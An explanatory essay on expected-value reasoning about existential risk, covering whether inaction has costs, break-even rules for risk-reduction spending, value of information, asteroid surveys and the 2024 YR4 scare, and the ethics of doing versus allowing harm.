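# Is ignoring a small existential risk itself a costly choice? Inaction in expected-value reasoning

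## What does it mean to say that ignoring a risk has a cost?

Expected-value reasoning is a way of choosing between options whose results are uncertain. For each option, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the option's expected value, and one picks the option with the highest sum. Philosophers, legal scholars and donors have applied the method to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Some of them conclude that a donor or government that ignores an unlikely catastrophe has still made a choice, and that the expected losses from that choice belong in the same calculation as the costs of acting.

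People argued over this in December 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) argued that the movement had staked far too much on the near-term arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. The evidence included a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI methods was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

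A commenter, Mjreard, answered that a risk could be called "unlikely" even if most experts put the chance at 10% or more, as they easily could, and that 10% is more than enough to justify what the movement does. Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that this doesn't show that most experts do put it that high. Mjreard estimated that the movement had only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year to commit, which seemed a reasonable amount for something so important if true.

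The next day, a commenter named Arepo called this reasoning possibly "dangerously wrong". Arepo wrote that AI safety might be harmful in expectation if it takes money and people that would otherwise have gone to nuclear disarmament or to better international relations. Mjreard replied on 7 December that the 10% argument already accounts for the good the money could have done elsewhere in the 90% of cases where transformative AI does not arrive this decade. Mjreard added that moving the money to nuclear disarmament "also implies harm" in the 10% of cases where transformative AI does arrive. Comparing the expected value of each use takes both losses into account.

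Arepo replied that the calculation would not necessarily favour AI. The result depends on how likely transformative AI is after this decade, on the yearly risk of other catastrophes, and on how much long-run harm those catastrophes would do to humanity. Arepo thought that if the other risks come to 1–2% a year, and a collapse of civilisation is nearly half as bad in expectation as extinction, the movement is spending too much on AI.

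The two were closer than they sounded. Both accepted that spending money on AI has a cost in work left undone elsewhere, and that withholding it has a cost too. They disagreed about how large those costs are. "Also implies harm" is true of every use of a limited budget. Neglecting AI implies harm if the AI danger is real, just as neglecting nuclear weapons does if a nuclear war is coming. So the phrase can't be used to decide where the money should go, only to reject the assumption that one of the two forms of neglect has no cost.

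### The vocabulary, applied to a house

In the simplest sense, ignoring a risk has a cost because whoever ignores it still bears the expected loss. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in any given year. The expected loss is $300 a year. An owner without fire insurance loses nothing in most years, but bears that expected loss every year.

(A real policy would probably cost more than $300, because the insurer has expenses to cover. People buy insurance anyway, since losing the whole house would hurt them much more than a thousand times as badly as losing $300. The "value" in expected value has to measure how much an outcome matters, and dollars do that only roughly.)

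An omission is a failure to act when one could have. For example, a homeowner might hear the smoke alarm chirping for a new battery and go back to bed without replacing it. Leaving a larger risk unaddressed is also an omission.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same money or effort. If the insurance premium would otherwise have bought new car brakes, the opportunity cost of the insurance is the safety those brakes would have given.

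Misallocation means spending on a risk when another use of the resources had higher expected value, as when a homeowner buys flood cover for a house on a hilltop but doesn't fix its frayed wiring. The choice has to be judged by the odds at the time, so buying fire insurance was not necessarily a mistake if the house never burns down. The philosopher Richard Chappell made a similar point in a comment under Bouchard's post, where he said that an election forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance has not necessarily done a bad job if that candidate wins.

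The comparison with insurance fits existential risk imperfectly. An insurer's money can help a family rebuild after a house fire only if they survive it, and no payout could compensate humanity for its own extinction. The spending that matters here therefore has to make the catastrophe less likely, which is more like rewiring the house than insuring it.

"Ignoring the risk has a cost" can mean that inaction has consequences, that those consequences can be large, or that one should act. Writers often move from one of these claims to the next without distinguishing them. Because nearly everyone accepts the first, this can make it seem that they accept the other two as well.

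### Inaction is an option with consequences

The classic argument that inaction is itself a choice is more than three centuries old. In *Pensées*, Pascal imagines an opponent who thinks it is wrong to bet either for or against God's existence, and that the right course is not to bet. Pascal replies, "you must wager. It is not optional." Everyone already lives in one way or the other, and abstaining has the same result as one of the bets. The opponent concedes this and raises a better objection, "I may perhaps wager too much." Pascal answers that the possible reward is infinite, so any finite stake is small by comparison. Someone weighing ordinary catastrophes can't appeal to an infinite reward, so they still have to consider whether they are staking too much.

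Bouchard did not deny that inaction is a choice. Chappell had asked whether the post relied on a rule of picturing the most likely future and doing what suits it, while ignoring less likely futures with higher stakes. Chappell thought such a rule would be disastrous for aviation safety, nuclear safety and every kind of insurance. Bouchard replied, "No, of course not," and gave three other reasons. Bouchard said that the chance of AGI in the next decade was much less than 0.05%, that nobody knew enough about how AGI would be built to prepare for it usefully, and that the same money would achieve vastly more later, once people did know. The first reason concerns how much there is to lose in expectation. The other two concern what money can buy now, and they add waiting as an option besides acting and ignoring the risk.

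The remaining dispute about inaction as such is moral. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and they can believe this and still agree that both choices have consequences.

### The consequences can be large

The best-known version of the claim that ignoring a risk has a cost is in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which argues that many theories of value imply that even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. In a passage that Thorstad quotes in order to criticise it in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Bostrom estimates that the expected loss from an existential catastrophe exceeds the value of 10<sup>16</sup> human lives, even without counting space colonisation or minds that run on computers. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability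 of 10<sup>-8</sup>, is therefore worth at least 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or a hundred million. Only about 10<sup>10</sup> people are alive today, so almost all of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives belong to people who do not exist yet, and the result depends on counting them.

The cost of ignoring a risk also depends on the probabilities, but Chappell (2025) argued in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that these need not be high. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a model of the future in which the stakes are 1 unit, and gives 1% probability to a model in which they are a million units. The expected stakes are then about 10,000 units, only about one of which comes from the model that is almost certainly right. Chappell concluded that showing the expected stakes are low requires showing either that the high-stakes model is vanishingly unlikely or that an equally weighty possibility on the other side cancels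 it out.

David Thorstad, a philosopher and a persistent critic of such estimates, replied in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), objecting to the 1%. Anyone can invent a scenario with vast stakes. Thorstad gives the example of a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and would assign it a probability below 10<sup>-100</sup>. Most strong claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities because they conflict with one another and so cannot all be true.

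Thorstad questions the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. In the versions behind the largest estimates of value, the risk is roughly 10–20% this century, soon falls by four or five orders of magnitude, and then stays low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give this combination of claims a probability near 1%, or even near 10<sup>-15</sup>, without an argument for that figure.

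Chappell answered in a comment that reasonable people differ about which claims start out implausible, and that neither side may treat its own starting point as the default. A house fire is also "implausible" in the sense that people don't expect one, yet they insure against it. The example shows that an unlikely risk isn't necessarily negligible, but it helps less with estimating the probability, because insurers have long records of house fires and nobody has a record of civilisations that came through a time of perils. The disagreement is therefore about how much evidence a probability needs before it can be used in an expected-value calculation. In the extreme case, a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger's absurd promise determines the result because the promised reward is large enough.

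### Therefore one should act

Greaves says in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the possible catastrophes are so large that a very slight cut in the odds of one "could plausibly score very highly" when judged by expected value. If so, addressing them should "plausibly" be among humanity's top priorities. The second "plausibly" is needed because large consequences give a reason to look for something to do, but don't guarantee that anything useful can be done or that it would be worth the resources it would take.

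Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, begins *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) with the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. If a wave like that comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, it kills 2,500 a year on average, and a government should compare the yearly cost of protection with that figure. Teaching coastal residents the warning signs, installing sirens and improving the emergency services would probably have cost less than any reasonable estimate of the losses. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but Posner judged that it would probably cost more than it was worth outside the most vulnerable or least valuable areas. Ignoring tsunamis has the same cost in both comparisons, so that cost alone does not determine whether a precaution is worthwhile.

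Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe* applied similar reasoning to asteroids. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) long review of the book, sets out the figures. An asteroid two kilometres across would kill 1.5 billion people, and the chance of a strike is about 1 in 250,000 a year. Posner valued each life at $2 million, using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. That makes the loss $3 quadrillion and the expected loss $12 billion a year. Actual spending on the threat was about $4 million a year. Posner calculated that this would be the right amount if the annual chance of a strike were about 1 in 800 million, some three thousand times lower than the estimated chance. He concluded that more money should go to the problem.

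Parson found Posner's conclusion persuasive but the method sloppy. The method is a variant of a rule that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 negligence case, under which someone who fails to take a precaution is liable if it would have cost less than the expected loss. Posner compares all the spending with all of the expected loss, but the right amount to spend depends on how much further spending would lower the probability. Parson points out that if no available measure can make a catastrophe less likely, the right amount to spend on preventing it is zero, however terrible it would be. If a cheap measure would remove the risk entirely, the right amount is far below the expected loss. Bouchard's remark that nobody yet knows how to prepare for AGI is a similar objection, and it could be correct even if Bouchard's 0.05% estimate were much too low.

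Arepo's point about nuclear disarmament was that a measure that works can still be a worse choice than another. Later in the same thread, Denkenberger, who declared an affiliation with ALLFED, a group that plans for feeding people after global disasters, described cuts to work on catastrophes other than AI. ALLFED and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had shrunk, and several other organisations had switched almost entirely to AI. Denkenberger thought the cuts had gone too far but had no exact figure for them. The shift towards AI had an opportunity cost, but we can't yet call it a misallocation because we don't know how much risk the lost work would have removed.

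## How does inaction enter the calculation?

Judging whether a shift of money like that one was a mistake means comparing the options by the same measures, usually in a decision table. Each row is something the donor could do, and each column is a way the world could turn out. The donor fills in the result of each action in each world, works out the expected value of each row and picks the highest. Inaction gets its own row, but working out what belongs in that row is harder than adding it to the table.

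### What "do nothing" stands for

A donor who turns down a grant application still has the money. They might give it to another charity, invest it and give it away later, or hold it for six months while they find out more about the application. A government that decides against a sea wall might build a hospital, or cut taxes and let households spend the money. These choices have very different results, so "do nothing" is too vague an option for an expected-value calculation. The donor or government has to specify what would happen to the money.

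Donors also have to forecast what would happen to the risk without the grant. *Defining Alternatives*, a guide to benefit-cost analysis, calls the option of not going ahead "no build" and describes it as a realistic picture of future conditions without the project. Another funder might pay for half the programme, or the risk might shrink for unrelated reasons. A donor who assumes that nothing else will change will credit the grant with improvements that would have happened anyway.

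Suppose a donor has $10 million and is considering a programme to make a global catastrophe less likely. The catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and would kill all 8 billion people now alive. The programme would lower that chance from 1% to 0.9999%. The same $10 million would save 2,000 lives if given to a charity that saves one life for every $5,000. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

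The table needs three columns because there may be no catastrophe, a catastrophe that the programme would prevent, or a catastrophe that it would not prevent. Results are measured in lives, and zero represents a world where there is no catastrophe and the money is not spent.

| Option | No catastrophe (99%) | Catastrophe the programme would prevent (0.0001%) | Catastrophe it would not prevent (0.9999%) | Expected value |
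|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the programme | 0 | 0 | −8 billion | −79,992,000 |
| Fund the charity | +2,000 | −8 billion + 2,000 | −8 billion + 2,000 | −79,998,000 |
| Leave the money in a drawer | 0 | −8 billion | −8 billion | −80,000,000 |

(Strictly, the 2,000 people whom the charity saves would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else. Since the catastrophe has a 1% chance, the table flatters the charity by about 20 lives.)

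The programme makes a difference only in the middle column, which has a probability of one in a million. In every other case, the donor would have done better to give to the charity. The programme still saves 6,000 more lives than the charity in expectation, because so many people would die without it in the one case where it helps.

### The break-even rule

The same comparison works for any numbers. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *r* the relative risk reduction that the programme achieves, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *B* the value of the best alternative use of the money. The expected values are then:

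- Fund the programme: −*p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*
- Fund the best alternative: −*p* × *L* + *B*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *p* × *r* × *L* − *B*. Neglecting the programme is therefore a mistake when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *B*, and funding it is a mistake when *p* × *r* × *L* is smaller. The probability and the risk reduction have to cover the same period, and *L* and *B* have to be in the same units.

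Parson found that Posner's asteroid calculation left out the *r* in this rule and used only the expected loss, *p* × *L*. The rule also covers a choice between two catastrophes. If the alternative is nuclear disarmament, *B* is the expected loss from nuclear war multiplied by the share of that loss the money would remove.

In the example, *p* × *L* is 80 million lives and *B* is 2,000, so the programme breaks even when *r* is 2,000 / 80 million = 0.000025, or one part in 40,000.

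| Probability (*p*) | Risk reduction (*r*) | Expected lives the programme saves | Compared with the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 8,000 | +6,000 |
| 1% | 0.000025 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.000001 | 80 | −1,920 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 800 | −1,200 |

If *r* is 0.0001, a donor who ignores the programme and gives to the charity saves 6,000 fewer lives in expectation than one who funds the programme. If *r* is 0.000001, funding the programme is the mistake, because it saves 1,920 fewer expected lives than giving to the charity. The probability and severity of the catastrophe are the same in both cases.

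The last row changes only the probability of the catastrophe, from 1% to 0.1%. The programme then has to cut that risk by one part in 4,000 to break even, and the version that was well worth funding is now worse than the charity. So a tenfold disagreement about *p* can reverse the decision even when both sides agree on everything else.

The absolute risk reduction needed is still *B* divided by *L*, though, which is one in 4 million at either probability. A donor who can estimate the chance of making a difference without estimating *p* and *r* separately can compare it with that figure.

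No experiment could distinguish a programme that removes one part in 10,000 of a risk from one that removes one part in a million, so the donor has to estimate *r* from an argument about how the programme would work. The donor only needs to know whether *r* is above or below one in 40,000, but an argument that allows any value between one in a million and one in 10,000 is too imprecise to show which.

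### Moving the baseline changes no ranking

People who disagree about inaction often seem to disagree about which outcome to count as zero. One person says the programme would save 8,000 lives, while another says not funding it would lead to 8,000 deaths. The next table measures the example's expected values from four different starting points.

| Option | Zero is no catastrophe, money unspent | Zero is the drawer | Zero is the charity | Zero is the programme |
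|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | −79,992,000 | +8,000 | +6,000 | 0 |
| Charity | −79,998,000 | +2,000 | 0 | −6,000 |
| Drawer | −80,000,000 | 0 | −2,000 | −8,000 |

Changing the baseline adds the same number to every option's value, so the ranking and the gaps between options don't change. The programme is always 6,000 lives ahead of the charity. People will call that difference a gain from acting if they measure from the charity, or a cost of neglect if they measure from the programme.

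The ratio between the options depends on the baseline. If the baseline is leaving the money in a drawer, the programme looks four times as good as the charity. If the baseline is a world without a catastrophe, the two totals differ by less than a hundredth of one percent, so the choice looks trivial. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither should affect the decision.

This is consistent with the warning from the US environmental regulator, EPA (2024), to its analysts that decisions about a study's scope and baseline can profoundly affect the results. A baseline in that sense is a forecast of what will happen without the policy, and a bad forecast gives the wrong gaps between the rows. Leaving out an option also distorts the comparison. If the only rows are "programme" and "drawer", even the version that saves 80 expected lives looks worth $10 million.

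### Counting the opportunity cost once

Comparing the rows already accounts for the opportunity cost. The programme saves 8,000 expected lives and the charity saves 2,000, so the difference is 6,000. Taking off another 2,000 as the programme's opportunity cost, which would leave 4,000, subtracts the charity's lives twice.

The mistake can reverse a decision. If *r* were 0.00004, the programme would save 3,200 expected lives, 1,200 more than the charity. Subtracting the charity's 2,000 a second time would give −800, and the donor would wrongly reject the programme.

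Supporters of a programme can also double-count, by adding the 8,000 lives gained by funding it to the 8,000 lost by neglecting it. These are the same lives, so the sum makes the programme look twice as good as it is. If *r* were 0.000015, the programme would save 1,200 expected lives, fewer than the charity, but the doubled figure of 2,400 would make it look better than the charity.

Mjreard was therefore right that a comparison of expected values already includes the good the money could have done elsewhere, as long as that alternative has its own row. A 10% chance of transformative AI only gives a value for *p*. Arepo's questions about other catastrophes were requests for *B*, and neither Mjreard nor Arepo estimated *r*.

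### Finding out first

The donor could also learn more before choosing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that *r* is 0.00025, in which case the programme saves 20,000 expected lives, and a 90% chance that it does nothing. The programme then saves 10% of 20,000, or 2,000, lives in expectation, the same as the charity.

Suppose a free test would reveal for certain whether the programme works. One time in ten the result is good, and the donor funds the programme and saves 20,000 expected lives. The other nine times the donor gives to the charity and saves 2,000. The average is 2,000 + 1,800, or 3,800 lives. Knowing the result before spending the money adds 1,800 expected lives, a gain called the value of information.

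Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test recognised a working programme 80% of the time but also passed a useless one 20% of the time, a donor who followed its results would save 3,080 expected lives, and the gain from testing would fall to 1,080. The gain would be zero if no result could change the donor's mind. For instance, if the donor already knew that *r* was either 0.0001 or 0.0002, both values would be above break-even, so there would be no reason to pay for a test to distinguish them.

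Waiting for the result is also risky, because the chance to act may disappear in the meantime. The people who would run the programme might take other jobs, or the catastrophe might happen. If the chance disappears, the donor can still give to the charity and save 2,000 lives, but loses the extra 1,800 expected from testing. The expected gain from testing therefore shrinks in proportion to the probability of that loss. It is 900 lives if the probability is 50%, and zero if the loss is certain.

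In this example waiting can't do worse than acting now, but only because the programme and the charity have the same expected value and the charity will still be available later. If the programme had a 20% chance of working, funding it straight away would be worth 4,000 expected lives. Testing first would be worth 5,600 if the window stayed open and 2,000 if it closed, so the donor should fund the programme without waiting for the test if the chance of the window closing is above about 44%. Calling for more research is therefore also a choice of one of the options in the table, and it can be worse than acting now.

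### Choices that cannot be undone

Waiting is most valuable when one of the options is permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the example of wild land that a developer wants to build on. Development can't be undone, so preserving the land for now keeps the option to develop it later. That option has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, as long as people will learn something useful in the meantime. The argument requires only a comparison of expected values in which waiting is a separate option, so it holds even for people who don't dislike risk.

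The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* works through a similar case, in which a forest could become farmland. The farmland's value is known, but the forest's value will become clear only later. Clearing the forest at that point is worth 140, while keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and only 60 if it doesn't.

If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing to keep the forest permanently is worth 190 on average. Waiting and then choosing is worth 230, because the owner keeps the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clears it if it doesn't. Clearing the forest today is therefore justified only if it is worth more than 230. An analyst who compared it only with permanent preservation would wrongly approve clearing at values between 190 and 230.

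"Option value" has more than one meaning. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that Arrow and Fisher's quantity differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole, and can't exceed it when the choice is all or nothing. The size of the effect in practice is also uncertain, and the OECD found only a handful of attempts to measure it. One study, of tropical forests in Costa Rica, found that option value justified keeping more forest, but that ordinary questions about how to value the forest mattered considerably more.

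Irreversibility can be a reason to wait before acting on a catastrophic risk, since a donor can't get back $10 million spent on a useless programme, but it can also be a reason not to wait too long, since humanity can't come back from extinction. The OECD makes the same point about global warming. Money spent on controlling emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that builds up during a delay may also be irreversible, so the OECD recommends including both in the calculation. It also notes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty won't be resolved, which is easy to forget when someone proposes waiting for better evidence about an event that has never happened.

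### Asteroid surveys

Scientists have estimated almost every term in the expected-value calculation for asteroids. According to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), an asteroid one kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe, hits Earth about once every 700,000 years. One 140 metres across, which could devastate a region, hits about once every 30,000 years.

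In 1998 the US Congress set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre by 2008. In 2005 it added a goal of finding 90% of those larger than 140 metres by 2020, but provided no money for the search. Dreier (2019) recounts in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that NASA was spending less than $4 million a year on its surveys at the time, less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff. Spending reached about $20 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014. Dreier thinks the arguments for surveys had been just as good in 2005, and that the money came largely because NASA now wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one.

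The surveys had a budget of $41 million in 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NASA is also building a $1.6 billion space telescope, NEO Surveyor, which it plans to launch by June 2028.

By August 2025 astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, with about 50 left to find, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). They had also found 11,373 larger than 140 metres, with about 14,000 left to find, so NASA had missed its 2020 target by a wide margin. NASA knows of no asteroid larger than 140 metres with a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years.

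These discoveries greatly reduced the estimated risk. Before the surveys, the National Research Council's experts put the expected toll at more than 1,000 deaths a year. With about 85% of the kilometre-sized asteroids found, the figure was 91. Both numbers are averages over very long periods in which almost every year has no deaths and a very few have enormous death tolls. Most of the original risk came from the largest objects, which are also the easiest to see.

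Asteroid surveys don't change any asteroid's course. The National Research Council compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing the street, which doesn't affect the cars. If the surveys had found an asteroid on a collision course decades ahead, people would have had time to try to deflect it. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid and altered its orbit, which showed that deflection might be possible. The surveys found no asteroid on a collision course, so the fall from 1,000 to 91 doesn't mean that they save 900 people a year. Like the donor's test, they were valuable beforehand because they could have revealed a problem that people might then have acted on.

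Part of the fall came from the 2010 estimate's new models of the tsunamis and explosions that smaller asteroids cause, rather than from telescopes. The underlying figures are also rough. *Asteroid Detection* (2013), a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites an earlier estimate of the risk that would remain after 2008, with a central figure of 155 deaths a year and a range from 36 to 813.

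Further asteroid surveys achieve less for the money. The asteroid researcher Alan Harris, whose calculations the National Research Council had used, estimated in 2012 that another 16 years of surveys would cost roughly $1 billion and lower the expected toll from 64 deaths a year to 33. That comes to about $2 million for each death avoided, which Harris considered expensive as insurance. He thought the real benefit of the surveys was the science.

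Harris's figure is a year's spending divided by a year's reduction in deaths. But a catalogue of orbits stays useful after the survey ends. If it reduced the toll by 31 deaths a year for a century, the cost would be nearer $320,000 per death avoided. That is still more than sixty times the $5,000 the example's charity needs to save a life, so on these numbers a donor choosing between the two should pick the charity. But a government would have reason to pay for the survey if its next-best use of the money was a road-safety scheme costing $2 million per life saved.

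The amount given also matters, because some goals need a minimum budget. The National Research Council judged that $10 million a year would never complete the search for 140-metre asteroids, while $50 million a year might complete it by 2030. About $250 million a year would also pay for a test of deflection. A donor who calculated *r* for the $50 million programme but gave only a fifth of the money couldn't assume getting a fifth of the result.

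### Waiting on 2024 YR4

In December 2024 a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid estimated to be 40 to 90 metres across. By late January its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which NASA has to alert the US government and the United Nations. The estimate rose to 2.3% and then, on 18 February, to 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). One more night of observations lowered it to 1.5%, and another to 0.28%. On 24 February the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its final notice, with the chance at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000 (IAWN, 2025).

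Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's centre for tracking these objects, had predicted this pattern earlier that month, saying the probability would probably rise and then fall rapidly to zero (Michigan Public, 2025). Astronomers start with a long stretch of space where the asteroid might be on the day, and Earth takes up a small part of it. If the stretch is 100 Earths long, the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations might shorten it to 32 Earths, and if Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. If further observations put Earth outside the stretch, the chance drops to near zero.

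A forecaster who expects this pattern shouldn't round the 3% down to zero in advance. Roughly 3 times in 100 the estimate would keep climbing until a collision was almost certain, and the average of all the possible later estimates has to equal the present one.

Waiting was clearly the right choice with the asteroid 2024 YR4. The possible impact was almost eight years away, and a few more nights of telescope observations cost very little and settled whether it would hit. If a government had committed to a deflection mission on 18 February, it would have paid for a mission that it could have learned within a week was unnecessary.

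The timing was fortunate, however. NASA expected the asteroid to be too faint to observe from after April 2025 until about June 2028. If the estimate had still been 3% in April, governments might have had to choose between preparing a mission on those odds and waiting three years, which would have left only four and a half years before the possible impact.

A stronger telescope can sometimes shorten the wait for better measurements. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 faded from view, it still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, and most people assumed the question would stay open until 2028. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, astronomers found two brief chances to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, and the new measurements ruled out a collision.

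The National Research Council estimated that changing an asteroid's orbit would take years to decades, so governments would probably have to begin before observations could confirm that it was going to hit. The council warned that governments might wait too long unless they had plans to start at some probability of impact well below 100%.

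## Is failing to prevent a catastrophe as bad as causing one?

A decision table counts every death equally, whatever its cause. The 8,000 expected deaths from leaving the donor's money unspent count the same as 8,000 from releasing a virus. Most people think releasing the virus would be far worse, and many moral theories imply the same. Someone who holds such a theory could accept all the arithmetic and still deny that neglecting a risk is as serious as the totals suggest.

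### Killing and letting die

The best-known pair of cases comes from a 1975 paper by the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones behaved as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die. On his view, when a killing seems worse, the reason must be something else, such as the killer's motive.

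The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several replies. In one, Warren Quinn distinguishes how hard an act is to justify from how bad it is when unjustified. The police can justify entering a home without permission more easily than a neighbour can, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Similarly, killing might require much stronger reasons than letting die, even if the two are equally bad when unjustified. Neither Smith nor Jones has a good reason, so their cases can't show whether killing is harder to justify.

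Philippa Foot explained the distinction between doing and allowing harm by looking at the chain of events that leads to the harm. Someone who starts the chain, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does harm. Someone who fails to stop it, or removes an obstacle that would have stopped it, allows harm. This is not quite the same as the distinction between acting and not acting. An actor who spoils a play by staying home on opening night does harm, while a donor who phones to cancel a payment can allow a child to starve.

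Foot thought doing harm was harder to justify than allowing it because people's rights against interference are stronger than their rights to help. Quinn defended this view by arguing that if others could injure or kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his own body, which would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this argument doesn't show that rights against interference are special, since one could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

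Fiona Woollard tried to fill this gap. She argues that something belongs to a person only if other people mustn't damage it and their needs don't give them an unlimited claim to use it. The first condition requires a constraint against doing harm, and the second requires a permission to allow some harm. In the 3:16 AM interview *On doing and allowing harm*, she gives the example of running a marathon for a life-saving charity. She has a moral reason to run, but nobody is entitled to demand that she justify staying at home.

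That permission would matter to someone who wanted to keep their $10 million, but the donor in the example has already decided to give the money away. Whether the donor funds the programme or the charity, they kill nobody and let some people die whom they could have saved. The distinction between killing and letting die therefore gives no reason to prefer one grant to the other.

### Objections to the distinction

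Shelly Kagan argued that nobody can define the distinction between doing and allowing harm in a way that both matches how people ordinarily sort cases and picks out something that matters morally. For example, some cases are misclassified if we say that an agent merely allows a harm when it would have happened even if the agent had never existed. Suppose a prince squanders his inheritance and begs for food from his elder brother, the king, who lets him starve. If the king had never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and lived, so this test implies that the king killed the prince, when he plainly only let him die.

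If one asks instead whether the harm would have happened had the agent behaved differently, every case of allowing harm counts as doing harm, including that of a bystander who could have saved a drowning swimmer but only watched. Foot and Woollard don't rely on either test, so these examples don't refute them, but their accounts also have hard cases. An enemy who pulls away a safety net seems to kill the person falling towards it, while a doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others seems only to let that patient die. Both remove an obstacle to a death, and philosophers still disagree about how to classify such cases.

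In Peter Singer's well-known example, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and could wade in to save the child, muddying only their clothes. Nearly everyone thinks the passer-by must do it, and Singer argued that people in rich countries are in much the same position towards distant strangers whom cheap aid would save. The example is good evidence of a duty to aid, but it doesn't show that walking past is as bad as holding the child under, and Singer's conclusion about aid doesn't depend on that. Foot could accept the duty, since she thought rights to help existed but were weaker than rights against interference.

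### A one-in-a-million risk to everyone

The programme in the example lowers each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one in a million, which is very different from pulling a particular child out of a pond. But low probability alone doesn't turn causing harm into allowing it. A poisoner whose dose has a 20% chance of failing still kills if it works. Suppose a laboratory runs an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, the same as if a donor declines to fund the programme. If the catastrophe happened, though, the laboratory would have killed everyone, while the donor would have let everyone die.

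Small probabilities create a problem for people who think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill pointed out in 2021 that almost anything a person does may lead, through an unforeseeable chain of events, to somebody's death. On this view, it seems that everyone should do as little as possible. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) explains that Mogensen and MacAskill argue that the unforeseeable benefits of ordinary behaviour don't cancel the harms, even if they are just as common, because doing good doesn't have the same special significance as doing harm.

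Charlotte Unruh replied in 2023 that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only if the behaviour raises someone's risk of harm in advance. The laboratory's experiment raises everyone's risk, while walking to the shops doesn't noticeably raise anyone's. Unruh's version of the distinction can therefore apply to risks as well as to harms that are certain. It is less clear how much weight the distinction should have when the risk is one in a million, because a rule against ever imposing such a risk on others would probably forbid driving.

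The duty to aid also changes when each person benefits so little. Nobody has as strong a claim to the programme as the drowning child has to rescue. But each person's share of the $10 million is about an eighth of a cent, and a one-in-a-million better chance of survival is worth $2 at the $2 million per life that Posner used. So even someone who compares people's claims one at a time, and refuses to add them up, has a reason to want the programme. That person might still prefer the charity if its 2,000 beneficiaries would otherwise almost certainly die, because each of them would have a far stronger claim than anybody has to the programme.

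It also matters who created the risk. Nathan Hanna imagines someone who poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it. The poisoner could use the time to save five strangers from drowning instead, but intuitively has to warn the drinker. A government that fails to secure its own nuclear weapons is more like the poisoner than like a passer-by who sees someone drowning, because it created the danger, whereas a government that fails to look for asteroids did not.

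### Omission bias

Psychologists have found that people often prefer a harm that results from inaction to an equal or smaller harm that results from action, a tendency called omission bias.

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied omission bias in *Reluctance to vaccinate* (1990). They asked subjects to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Subjects gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, reported that most subjects answered well below 9 in 10,000. The reluctant subjects averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine. A parent who refuses a vaccine with a risk of 6 in 10,000 leaves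 the child with an extra 4 in 10,000 chance of dying.

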